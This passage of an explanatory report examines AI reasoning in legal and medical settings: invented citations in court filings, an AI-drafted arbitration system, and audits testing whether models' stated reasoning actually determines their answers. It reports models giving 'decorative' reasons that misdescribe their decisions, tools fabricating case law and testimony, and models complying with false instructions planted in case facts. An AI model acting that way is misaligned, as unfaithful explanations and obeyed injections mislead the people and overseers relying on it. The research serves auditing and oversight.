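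The penalties vary widely. Many people who represent themselves receive only a warning, while a New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions and ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. AI tools can invent evidence as well as precedents. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT.

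Products made for lawyers also produce false citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Current versions may do better, but Charlotin's database still lists such tools in cases from April 2026. UNC Law Library also reports a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

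These checks cover a small part of what makes an argument sound. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist. It takes much longer to discover that a real case does not support the argument, or that a later decision has limited that case. Charlotin records misrepresented cases as well as fabricated ones, but a misrepresentation is harder to catch and easier to defend as a difference of interpretation.

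### An arbitrator that uses AI to draft awards

Judges and arbitrators also use AI. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because AI had invented all its legal citations. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it drive the decision. Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026) explains that the court relied on the principle that whoever decides a case must also hear it.

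The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of arbitration services, uses AI openly and with the parties' consent. In November 2025 it launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The system learned from more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and experts then refined it. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* calls this refinement "expert human calibration".

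Past awards show how arbitrators write and what they usually decide, but they are a less certain source of sound reasoning. American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, which exclude ordinary mistakes of law, so an error in the training material may never have come before an appeal court. An award also contains only the reasons the arbitrator chose to publish, and little about the alternatives considered and rejected.

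A case goes through the following stages, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises each submission, and the parties confirm or correct the summary.
3. The AI prepares a timeline and summaries of the case and its main issues, on which the parties can comment.
4. The human arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues.
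5. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
6. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A contractor, for example, can correct a summary that misstates its argument about late payment, but if the AI later misreads the payment clause while analysing the issue, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is final. Parties to an ordinary arbitration do not see the arbitrator's drafts either.

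Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The association emphasises that a human decides every case. The AI's draft includes only brief reasoning, and the arbitrator may approve it unchanged or edit or rewrite any part. The award is normally due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback stage. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors but cannot revisit the decision on the claims.

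A losing party would find it hard to learn how much the human arbitrator contributed, because the parties agree not to call the arbitrator to testify and the association can withhold case documents that it considers privileged or confidential. The association reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, which matters in a dispute over a modest sum. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns that arbitrators may rely too much on the AI's analysis and notes that it is largely unknown how courts will treat such awards. Figures on how often arbitrators change the proposed outcome would help show whether they rely on the AI too much.

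### Which properties the rules demand

The table compares these rules with the five properties of reasoning that people can check and correct.

| Rule | Kept record | Legible reasons | Sound reasons | Faithful reasons | Correction that takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Indirectly | Yes | Partly | Yes, but without a test | Right to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes, but not necessarily the trace | No | No | No | No |
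| AI Act, Article 13 | No | Partly, for the organisation using the system | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Partly, for the supervisor | No | No | Power to override |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for the affected person | No | Unclear | No |
| Draft Rule 707 | No | Usually, through an expert | Yes | Partly | No |
| ABA Opinion 512 | No | No | Yes, through the lawyer's checks | No | Before filing |
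| Sanctions for invented citations | No | No | Only for authorities | No | After the fact |
| AI Led Arbitration Rules | Partly | Brief reasons | Through human review | No | Before the award |

Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies, which is a reason to keep the trace, but it must not keep identifiable personal data for longer than necessary.

None of the rules requires that correcting a reasoning step in one case prevent the same error in later ones. The GDPR calls for measures to minimise errors, and the AI Act obliges developers to fix systems that do not comply with it, but a single bad inference about a contract or a patient does not necessarily breach either law. The rules also do not require evidence that a model's stated reasons determined its answer. Researchers can test this, for example by swapping the legal authority in a question and checking whether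 the answer changes.

### Whether an explanation must describe the computation

One view is that an explanation has to describe how the model actually reached its result, because people can't properly contest a decision without knowing what produced it. Suppose a model advises a court to disbelieve an asylum seeker because of her nationality, but writes that her dates are inconsistent. She could prove every date correct without addressing the real cause. The Austrian credit case is a milder example, in which the company's explanation suggested good credit but its assessment was the opposite. The CJEU's words "actually applied" support this view. So does the need for consistency, because reasons that didn't affect this case are a poor guide to how the model will treat the next one.

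The opposing view is that a model's explanation needs only to justify the result, and that anyone can check the justification regardless of what happened inside the network. The law treats human judges this way. A judge may settle on an outcome by intuition and write the reasons afterwards, and an appeal court will ask whether the reasons fit the evidence and the law without investigating the judge's thoughts. A printout of billions of weights would be useless to a litigant, and the CJEU offers this view some support, since it rejected both the bare formula and the account of every step as explanations.

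The comparison with judges is weaker than it seems, because a model is not bound by the reasons it gave yesterday. A judge who rules that late notice defeats a claim has to apply the same rule next month or explain the difference, and appeal courts can enforce that. Judges must also step aside if they have a personal interest in the case, so the law does address what might really be influencing them. Still, the asylum seeker needs only a true account of which facts and rules made a difference to the result, not a full description of the computation. Such an account seems close to what the CJEU requires.

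The model's computation matters much less if an arbitrator works through the documents and adopts only reasons that she would defend herself. But if she approves the model's draft after a quick read, the parties see a justification for a decision that the model effectively made. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell the difference without an obvious sign such as a hallucination. The Quebec award had such a sign, because anyone could look up its authorities and find nothing, but it would probably have stood if the citations had been real.

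## Testing whether the stated reasoning determines the answer

A lawyer can check that a cited case exists, but that does not show whether the case affected the model's answer. Researchers investigate this with perturbation tests, in which they change one element of the question or the reasoning trace and observe whether the reasoning and the answer change too. Two audits from 2026 applied such tests to medical and legal questions. Both report that models' stated reasons often have little influence on their answers, although some of the figures can be explained without drawing that conclusion.

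### How a perturbation test works

The 58-year-old man in the stroke example has a correct score of 2 because he has hypertension and diabetes. An auditor could test a model on his case like this:

1. Give the model the case and keep its trace and answer.
2. Change one fact and work out what should follow. If the notes now rule out hypertension, the correct score falls to 1.
3. Run the model on the edited case without showing it the first trace.
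4. Check whether the new trace takes account of the change, and whether the answer changes.
5. Run the original case several more times, and again with harmless changes of wording, to see how often the answer changes for no good reason.

The auditor can also edit the trace without changing the question. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists four standard ways to do this: cutting the trace short and asking for an answer immediately, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, paraphrasing the opening steps, and replacing the trace with meaningless filler such as dots. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the trace, the model probably didn't need the trace to reach it. *CASE* (2026) cites a comparison in which cutting the trace short and using filler were among the most reliable methods. It also describes tests that alter the model itself.

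The answer alone does not show whether the model followed its stated reasoning. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have ignored the new fact, or it may have taken the fact into account and correctly found that it made no difference. Raising the man's age from 58 to 60, for example, should not affect his score. If the answer changes, the model may have followed its stated reasoning, or it may be so unstable that almost any edit changes its answer.

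A changed answer can be evidence against the trace. If the man's score drops when only his creatinine changes, and neither trace mentions creatinine, the traces omit something that influenced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* therefore warns that a changed answer alone does not show that the original explanation was faithful. An auditor has to examine the trace and the answer together.

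### An audit of medical reasoning

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four collections of multiple-choice medical questions. The study used 30 types of edit, 17 to the reasoning trace and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 responses. The question edits include reversing the severity of a condition, negating a symptom ("reports" becomes "does not report"), and changing the patient's age or sex.

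Xu and colleagues' main measure is the chain-decoupling rate, the share of edits after which the trace does not mention the new fact and the answer does not change. They calculated it for the 11 models whose traces they had, using 10,615 questions with edits to age, sex, severity or negation.

In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that people get when they climb too fast. The model correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years produce too many red blood cells. But in its new trace, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", reasoned about the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again. Doctors sometimes use acetazolamide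 for the chronic illness too, so the answer is defensible, but the model's reasons are about a different disease from the one in the question.

On average, the chain-decoupling rate was 72.9%. The table shows all four possible outcomes for the average and for four of the models.

| Model | Trace mentions change, answer stays | Trace mentions change, answer changes | No mention, answer stays (chain-decoupling rate) | No mention, answer changes |
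|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B distilled version) | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Meditron-7B | 13.5% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 52.5% |

The last two models have unusually low rates, but this does not make them more faithful. Meditron-7B, a medical model, changed its answer without mentioning the edit more than half the time, and its accuracy was only 24%, about the same as guessing. The small DeepSeek model, which learned its reasoning style from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, was somewhat better at mentioning a change and acting on it, but it also often changed its answer without explanation. At the other extreme, two medical models had rates of 89% and 96%, partly because their traces averaged only about 21 words. Without those two, the average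 falls to 68.5%.

A program checked whether each trace mentioned the edit by searching for the new word, so it could miss a trace that expressed the same fact differently. Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge every case by meaning. The average rose slightly, to 74.3%, so the word search does not explain the result.

### What the clinicians' review changes

Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly changed the correct answer, although the stricter of the two found 38% ambiguous. An unchanged answer is therefore usually defensible. Counting it as a failure would often penalise a model for being right, so the evidence has to come from the reasoning trace.

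The clinicians' finding also creates a problem for the chain-decoupling rate, because a faithful trace does not need to mention every fact in the question. If a patient's age has no bearing on which drug to use, a trace that omits the new age may accurately describe how the model chose the drug. The rate counts that omission in the same way as the mountain sickness trace, which contradicts the question. A separate count of traces that repeat the old fact after the question has changed would be more informative.

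The cases in which the answer changed without any mention of the edit in the trace, 16.6% on average, are harder to excuse. The models always chose the most probable next word, which removes most of the random variation between runs, so the edit almost certainly changed the answer.

The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers. One considered 17.3% of them harmful, the other considered 33.3% harmful, and both considered the same 13.3% harmful. In one case, changing the patient's demographic details led a model to treat signs resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent.

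### Corrupting or removing the trace

Xu and colleagues also edited the traces and let the models continue from the edited versions. They removed half the steps, deleted or swapped individual steps, changed a number, or inserted an irrelevant sentence. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original scores. The two models that lost more than 3 points had very short or malformed traces before editing.

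Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer in 17% of cases when the researchers cut its trace short, but in only 1% when they inserted an irrelevant sentence. Presumably some of the changes corrected mistakes and others introduced them. The models still had the original question, so they could work out the answer from scratch.

In another test, nine models answered without writing any trace. The median model scored 0.4 points higher that way, so these exam questions mostly did not require written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points higher without a trace. Xu and colleagues call the traces "decorative", meaning that they do not drive the choice of answer. That seems wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, because writing a trace lowered its score by 12 points and so must have influenced its answers. Xu and colleagues add that "decorative" is a weaker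 claim than "unfaithful", and that a decorative trace may still help a reader check the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a similar test of three closed-source models on 100 medical exam questions. The researchers blanked out one step of the written reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. *A rubric landscape* reports that removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps, and improved it about as often as it harmed it. But removing steps one at a time can understate their importance. If two symptoms each point to the same diagnosis, a model can lose either one and still reach that diagnosis.

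### An audit of legal reasoning

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to see whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authority it names. When told to name the authority behind their verdict, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of responses. This mostly shows that they followed instructions, since the question usually contained the name.

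The main test keeps the facts of a case the same but changes the authority the model must apply. In an example from Sadhu and colleagues, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. The model decides first whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the named article should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

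The researchers adapted the test to three other datasets. For US Supreme Court opinions, they asked whether the case was mainly about criminal procedure and then whether it was mainly about economic activity. For confidentiality agreements, they swapped one contractual obligation for another. In CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision and chooses which of five legal rulings fits. For this dataset, they changed only the name of the cited precedent, to "Doe v. Roe".

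| Data | Verdict changed after the swap, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where the correct verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 30.0% to 76.7% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| CaseHOLD | 0.0% to 21.7% | Not tested |

The ranges run from the least to the most responsive model. The last column covers fewer models for the first two sets. A second pair of human rights articles and a second pair of Supreme Court subjects gave broadly similar results.

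CaseHOLD has the lowest figures, but they are also the easiest to explain without assuming faulty reasoning. The excerpt may contain enough information to identify the ruling without the name of the precedent, so a lawyer might also choose the same ruling after the swap. For the other data, the middle column has the same weakness as unchanged answers in medicine, because an unchanged verdict may be correct if the facts violate neither article. The last column includes only cases where the correct verdict is yes for one authority and no for the other, so a model that answered both questions correctly would change its verdict every time.

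Even there, a model may apply both authorities but get one of them wrong. Suppose it answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. Its verdict changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong, so the expected rate of change is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the original questions would imply changes in about 80% of the human rights cases, 72% of the Supreme Court cases and 64% of the contract cases. The actual figures were 48%, 33% and 67%.

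This calculation is rough because the model's accuracy may differ for the substituted authority. But it suggests that Qwen3-8B often failed to respond to the authority in the court cases, while ordinary mistakes could explain its whole shortfall on contracts.

Some of the changes that did occur may not reflect legal reasoning. Rewording the human rights question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Replacing the article with a placeholder that has no legal force altered 10.0% to 51.7%, and two Qwen models changed their verdicts more often with the placeholder than with the real substitute. Sadhu and colleagues accept that they could not fully separate the effect of the authority from that of asking a different question.

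The samples are also small. Each model saw 30 cases per pair of authorities, so a single case changes a rate by more than 3 percentage points. Qwen3-14B changed its verdict in 31.0% of human rights cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 48.3%. Only 10 to 12 contract cases per model had different correct verdicts. The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt that a citation proves how a model decided, but it does not reliably rank the models.

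Sadhu and colleagues also planted false instructions in the case facts, and the models usually complied with them.

### When the model settles on its verdict

The legal audit also examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model produces at each point in a text and uses to compute the next word. The researchers converted the hidden state at the end of each sentence of the trace directly into probabilities for the possible verdicts, a technique called the logit lens. If one verdict scored at least 1.5 times as high as the next highest, they recorded it as the model's current verdict. For the human rights cases, they had to use a rougher method, counting words associated with each outcome among the 200 most probable next words.

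The commitment step is the earliest sentence from which the recorded verdict stays the same until the end. If the readings for five sentences are unclear, no, yes, yes and yes, the model commits at the third sentence. Researchers can check whether the model named the authority before or after that point. If it committed first, it probably added the authority to justify the verdict.

In the human rights cases, no model committed before naming the article. But the models usually named the article in their first sentence, and the researchers took no measurement before that sentence ended. They acknowledge that their method might have missed an earlier commitment.

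They also checked whether the models named the authority again after committing. In the Supreme Court cases, Qwen3-14B always did, yet it changed its verdict in only 30% of swaps. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, never did but changed its verdict in 70% of swaps. A lawyer therefore cannot assume that a statute mattered more just because the trace mentions it repeatedly.

### Why faithfulness scores fail where models are wrong

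An audit describes a model's general behaviour, but a doctor or lawyer wants to know whether to trust a particular trace. Researchers have turned perturbation tests into scores for judging individual traces. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares such scores with human labels on about 1,300 traces covering logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology.

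Each score was measured by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.0. Using only whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696, at least as good as any of the specialised metrics, because 69% of the unfaithful traces led to wrong answers. The better metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67 among correct answers, but none did detectably better than chance among wrong ones. A language model that read and judged the traces did better, though its AUROC also fell, from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

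A common metric removes reasoning steps one at a time and treats a trace as faithful if the answer depends on them. It did worse than chance at telling faithful traces from unfaithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.349. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that has solved a problem can often work out the answer again after losing a step, so the metric marks its trace as unfaithful. A model that has built an argument around an answer it took from elsewhere may be unable to reach that answer again, so the metric marks its trace as faithful.

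The same explanation weakens the evidence from medical tests that delete reasoning steps. If the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the model may have learned the medicine well enough to answer without it, so the result does not show that the step misdescribed the model's reasoning.

Human labels are also an uncertain standard. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* points out that nobody has a definitive record of a model's underlying reasoning, and questions whether people can judge faithfulness by reading a trace. The correctness of the answer may also have influenced the people who labelled these traces.

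Angdembay and colleagues partly address this with a test that needs no human labels. They took problems a model had answered wrongly, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal metric again pointed the wrong way, scoring 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for another.

A finer measure uses the model's confidence as well as its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted a step, cut off everything after it, and compared how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the best alternative. Their score is the percentage by which this margin shrinks:

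(margin with the clean trace − margin with the corrupted trace) ÷ size of the clean margin × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 2, the score is 50. Two small models scored above 96 on arithmetic problems, so they depended heavily on their written steps. But on logic puzzles, Gemma-2-9B got 99% of the answers right and scored −52.5, meaning that corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. In all three models tested, steps after roughly the first 70% to 85% of the trace contributed little.

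Developers of faithfulness scores could test them before anyone relies on them. *SIFT* (2026) proposes that a detector's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves a reasoning trace's faithfulness unchanged, and should change when an edit makes a faithful trace unfaithful or the reverse. A hospital that wants to buy an automated faithfulness check could ask the vendor for results on both conditions, reported separately for correct and wrong answers.

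### Larger and newer models

Both audits mostly used small or older models. The open models in the medical audit have 7 to 14 billion weights. Its three closed-source models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers stored only these models' answers, so they could not calculate a chain-decoupling rate for them. The legal audit's one 70-billion-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict in 40% of human rights cases, within the range of the smaller models, but in 76.7% of Supreme Court cases, more than any other model. Size may help with some tasks and not others.

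Evidence from larger models suggests that whether the stated reasoning determines the answer depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the classifiers could identify the answer long before it appeared in the trace, and the models kept writing after the answer was effectively settled. On difficult science questions that required several steps, the researchers found more signs of genuine reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the classifiers' predictions also shifted substantially.

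Boppana and colleagues took their easy questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and Xu and colleagues used its medical part. The chain-decoupling rate may therefore be high partly because models can answer such exam questions from memory. Models might need the trace more for a patient with several interacting diseases, but the medical audit did not test such cases.

There seems to be no comparable published audit of current flagship models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, on medical or legal questions. Their failure rates may differ from those of an 8-billion-weight model from 2024, but greater capability may not have solved the problem. Such an audit would be difficult because their vendors do not release the raw traces.

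### What an auditor can do when the vendor withholds the trace

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newer models return no readable reasoning by default. They do return an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers can pass back to continue a conversation. Several models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says summarising prevents misuse. On an earlier page, *extended thinking*, Anthropic invited customers who needed the full output of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

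OpenAI follows a similar policy. Its *Reasoning models* says that customers can see how many tokens a model used for reasoning and can opt in to a summary, but cannot see the raw text. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the raw text is hidden for safety reasons. The cloud company Vercel also describes the summary option in its instructions for using GPT-6 Astra.

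Google offers summaries of its models' thoughts with a cryptographic signature, though a summary may be missing, according to Google's *Gemini の思考*. Google used to return the thoughts themselves. When developers asked about the missing thoughts in the forum thread *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, a reply confirmed that Google had stopped returning them.

The available tests depend on what the auditor can see.

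| Test | Open model run by the auditor | Vendor returns a summary | Vendor returns only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a fact and check the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether the reasoning mentions the change | Yes | Only in the summary | Only in any reasons given with the answer |
| Cut short or corrupt the original trace | Yes | No | No |
| Read the verdict from hidden states | Yes | No | No |

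If a summary does not mention an edited fact, the trace may not have used the fact, or the summarising model may have left it out. An auditor could still calculate a chain-decoupling rate from summaries, but should report it as a result about the summaries. That result is useful because the summary may be the only account of the reasoning that a doctor sees.

The most practical test is to change whatever the visible explanation presents as decisive. *Position* (2026) describes this method for reasoning traces, and it works equally well for a summary or for reasons given in the answer. Suppose a model advises that a supplier's claim fails because the supplier gave notice after the 14-day deadline. The auditor changes the notice date to day 10 and reruns the case. If the model now accepts the claim, the deadline did affect the result. If it still rejects the claim, the stated reason was not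 decisive, at least not on its own. The auditor should then check whether the contract contains a second ground for rejection before calling the explanation unfaithful.

The auditor should also change something irrelevant, such as the supplier's name. Running the original, the version with the changed date and the version with the changed name 20 times each takes 60 requests per case. A firm can afford this for a sample of cases before it adopts a tool and after each update, but probably not for every contract. The test also detects only the influences that the auditor thinks to check.

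A hospital or law firm can negotiate for more access when it buys the tool. It could ask the vendor to run trace-level tests on an agreed set of cases, or to let an independent auditor read raw traces under a confidentiality agreement. It should also keep the summary and any encrypted copy of the reasoning with its record of each case, since a court might later order the vendor to decrypt the copy, if the vendor still can.

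An organisation can instead run an open model itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how services hosting its open gpt-oss models can return the full trace, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer. An auditor can then corrupt steps and read hidden states, as in the two audits. But open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so a hospital may have to choose between a more accurate answer and reasoning it can test more thoroughly.

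## Checking whether each step is sound

A perturbation test can show that a reason influenced the answer, but not that the reason was sound. Doctors and lawyers can judge soundness by reading each step, but they do not have time to do this for every trace, so researchers train other models to do it. Researchers call such a model a process reward model because developers can also use its scores as rewards in training.

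### Cutting the trace into steps and labelling them

Reasoning traces are usually split into steps crudely. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, started a new step at every blank line. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, which also introduced the urology cases, split traces at punctuation marks. A step split this way can contain both a true claim and a false one, but it gets only one label. *FaithMed* (2026) splits traces by action. Each step combines reasoning with a search or an answer, and the criteria for judging it depend on what the model is doing. For example, a search has to acquire useful evidence, and the next step has to appraise that evidence and apply it to the patient.

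A process reward model learns from labeled steps. Experts can mark each step right or wrong, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge can do the same work cheaply. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without a reader. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. A model called the completer continues the solution several times from that step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly, and its hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise.

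Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model for mathematics on each of the three kinds of label and tested whether it could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The average score was 40.1 with sampled continuations, 46.5 with an LLM judge and 56.5 with human labels, although the human-labelled dataset was less than a third of the size of the others. The first two models learned from the same solutions, so comparing them is fair. The human labels came from a different dataset, which may explain part of the higher score.

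### How sampling can reward a false step

Take one step from each trace in the stroke example, where the correct score is 2. Suppose the completer continues eight times from each step, with these invented results:

| Step | True? | Continuations that reach 2 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is 58, so age adds no points | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| His creatinine is 1.4, so he probably has hypertension: 1 point | No | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |

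The true step comes first, when the completer still has most of the rules to apply, and three attempts from it go wrong. Only one attempt fails from the false step, which comes later, when the running total happens to be right. Hard labels therefore train the reward model to treat both steps as correct, and soft labels train it to score the false one higher. A stricter threshold would not help, because any threshold that rejects the false step also rejects the true one.

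With other patients, the fault would show only some of the time. If the man's creatinine were normal, most continuations would end at a total of 1. But if one of the eight took the hypertension from his notes and corrected the total, the step's hard label would still be 1. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on these labels estimates only the completer's potential to reach the right answer from a given step.

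Reward models also miss errors in real solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested them on mathematical solutions that had a correct answer but at least one wrong step. Math-Shepherd's model identified the error in about 14% of them on average, and no other existing open model reached 50%. The researchers then trained models only on solutions in which sampling and an LLM judge placed the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. These models identified 54% and 58% of the errors.

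Sampling also requires a known correct answer, which questions of clinical judgement often lack.

### What a process reward model receives and returns

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a process reward model as taking the question and the trace up to the current step as input and producing a score between 0 and 1. In one common design, the model predicts either a plus or a minus sign at the end of each step, and the probability of the plus sign is the score.

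During training, each score *r* is compared with the step's label *y* through the cross-entropy loss:

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

If a step is correct (*y* = 1) and the model gives it a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the model gives it a score of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, so training changes the weights more.

Suppose a trained step checker scores the four steps of a reasoning trace 0.97, 0.31, 0.94 and 0.96. A user who wants one score for the trace can take the lowest (0.31), multiply them all (0.27) or take the last (0.96). *MAPLE* (2026), a method for medical questions, uses the lowest because one wrong step may invalidate the conclusion. But Zhang and colleagues found that the last score selected correct answers best when the training labels came from sampling. That makes sense if each score predicts whether the final answer will be correct, since the last prediction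 uses the most information. A hospital that buys a step checker should therefore ask how the vendor labelled the training steps, because a low score could mean either that the step is false or that the final answer will probably be wrong.

### Planted errors in medical reasoning

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a medical test for step checkers. It has 6,500 questions, each with one correct trace and one corrupted trace, and 113,910 labelled steps. Language models planted errors of 14 types. Some change the content of a trace, for example by altering a number, replacing a medical fact, inventing a finding or reversing cause and effect. Others remove content, such as a safety check, a prerequisite step or some of the diagnoses the doctor should still be considering. In one example, the corrupted trace includes an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours,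 and relies on it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma.

The project employed 86 physicians to review the labels. When two of them independently labelled the same 5,763 steps, they agreed on 84.7%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 candidates whose corrections lacked that support. This probably removed some errors that doctors catch and models miss, so the benchmark may be easier than real review.

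The overall score in the table averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. The first two columns refer to steps in corrupted traces.

| Checker | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.0% | 72.3% | 67.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
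| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's own examples | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |

QwQ-32B flags the most wrong steps, but only because it flags nearly every step. GPT-5.4 scored best of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues simply prompted to act as judges, but it still rejected about a quarter of the correct steps. A doctor who had to check that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

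The small trained model does much better. It flags the first wrong step in 92.3% of corrupted traces and raises a false alarm in only 2.0% of the correct ones. Without physician review, the share of wrong steps it found fell by about 6.6 percentage points. However, the model was trained on errors planted by the same procedure as those in the test, an advantage GPT-5.4 did not have. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that naturally occurring mistakes may look different.

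They also used the trained model to choose among 64 answers to each exam question. Picking the answer with the best-scoring trace did worse than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by score helped in all six, but by at most 1.1 points.

### A verifier that looks things up

A checker that relies on its own memory can approve a false claim because it has learned the same mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a verifier called Med-TIV to consult a collection of medical texts. It receives a question and a reasoning trace, comments on the trace, writes a search query and reads the retrieved documents. It can repeat this several times, using what it has found to write the next query. It then judges whether the trace contains any error.

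The training data labeled each trace as a whole, not its individual steps. The verifier attempted each case eight times, and the researchers kept only the cases with both successful and failed attempts, because the verifier would learn little from the rest. An attempt earned a reward if its verdict was right and its output followed the required format.

The researchers then had a small model write up to 32 traces per question and used Med-TIV to select the answer. Compared with the small model alone, accuracy rose by a relative 23.5% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and by a relative 32.0% on the harder MedXpertQA. Med-TIV needed an eighth as many traces as earlier reward models to reach the same accuracy.

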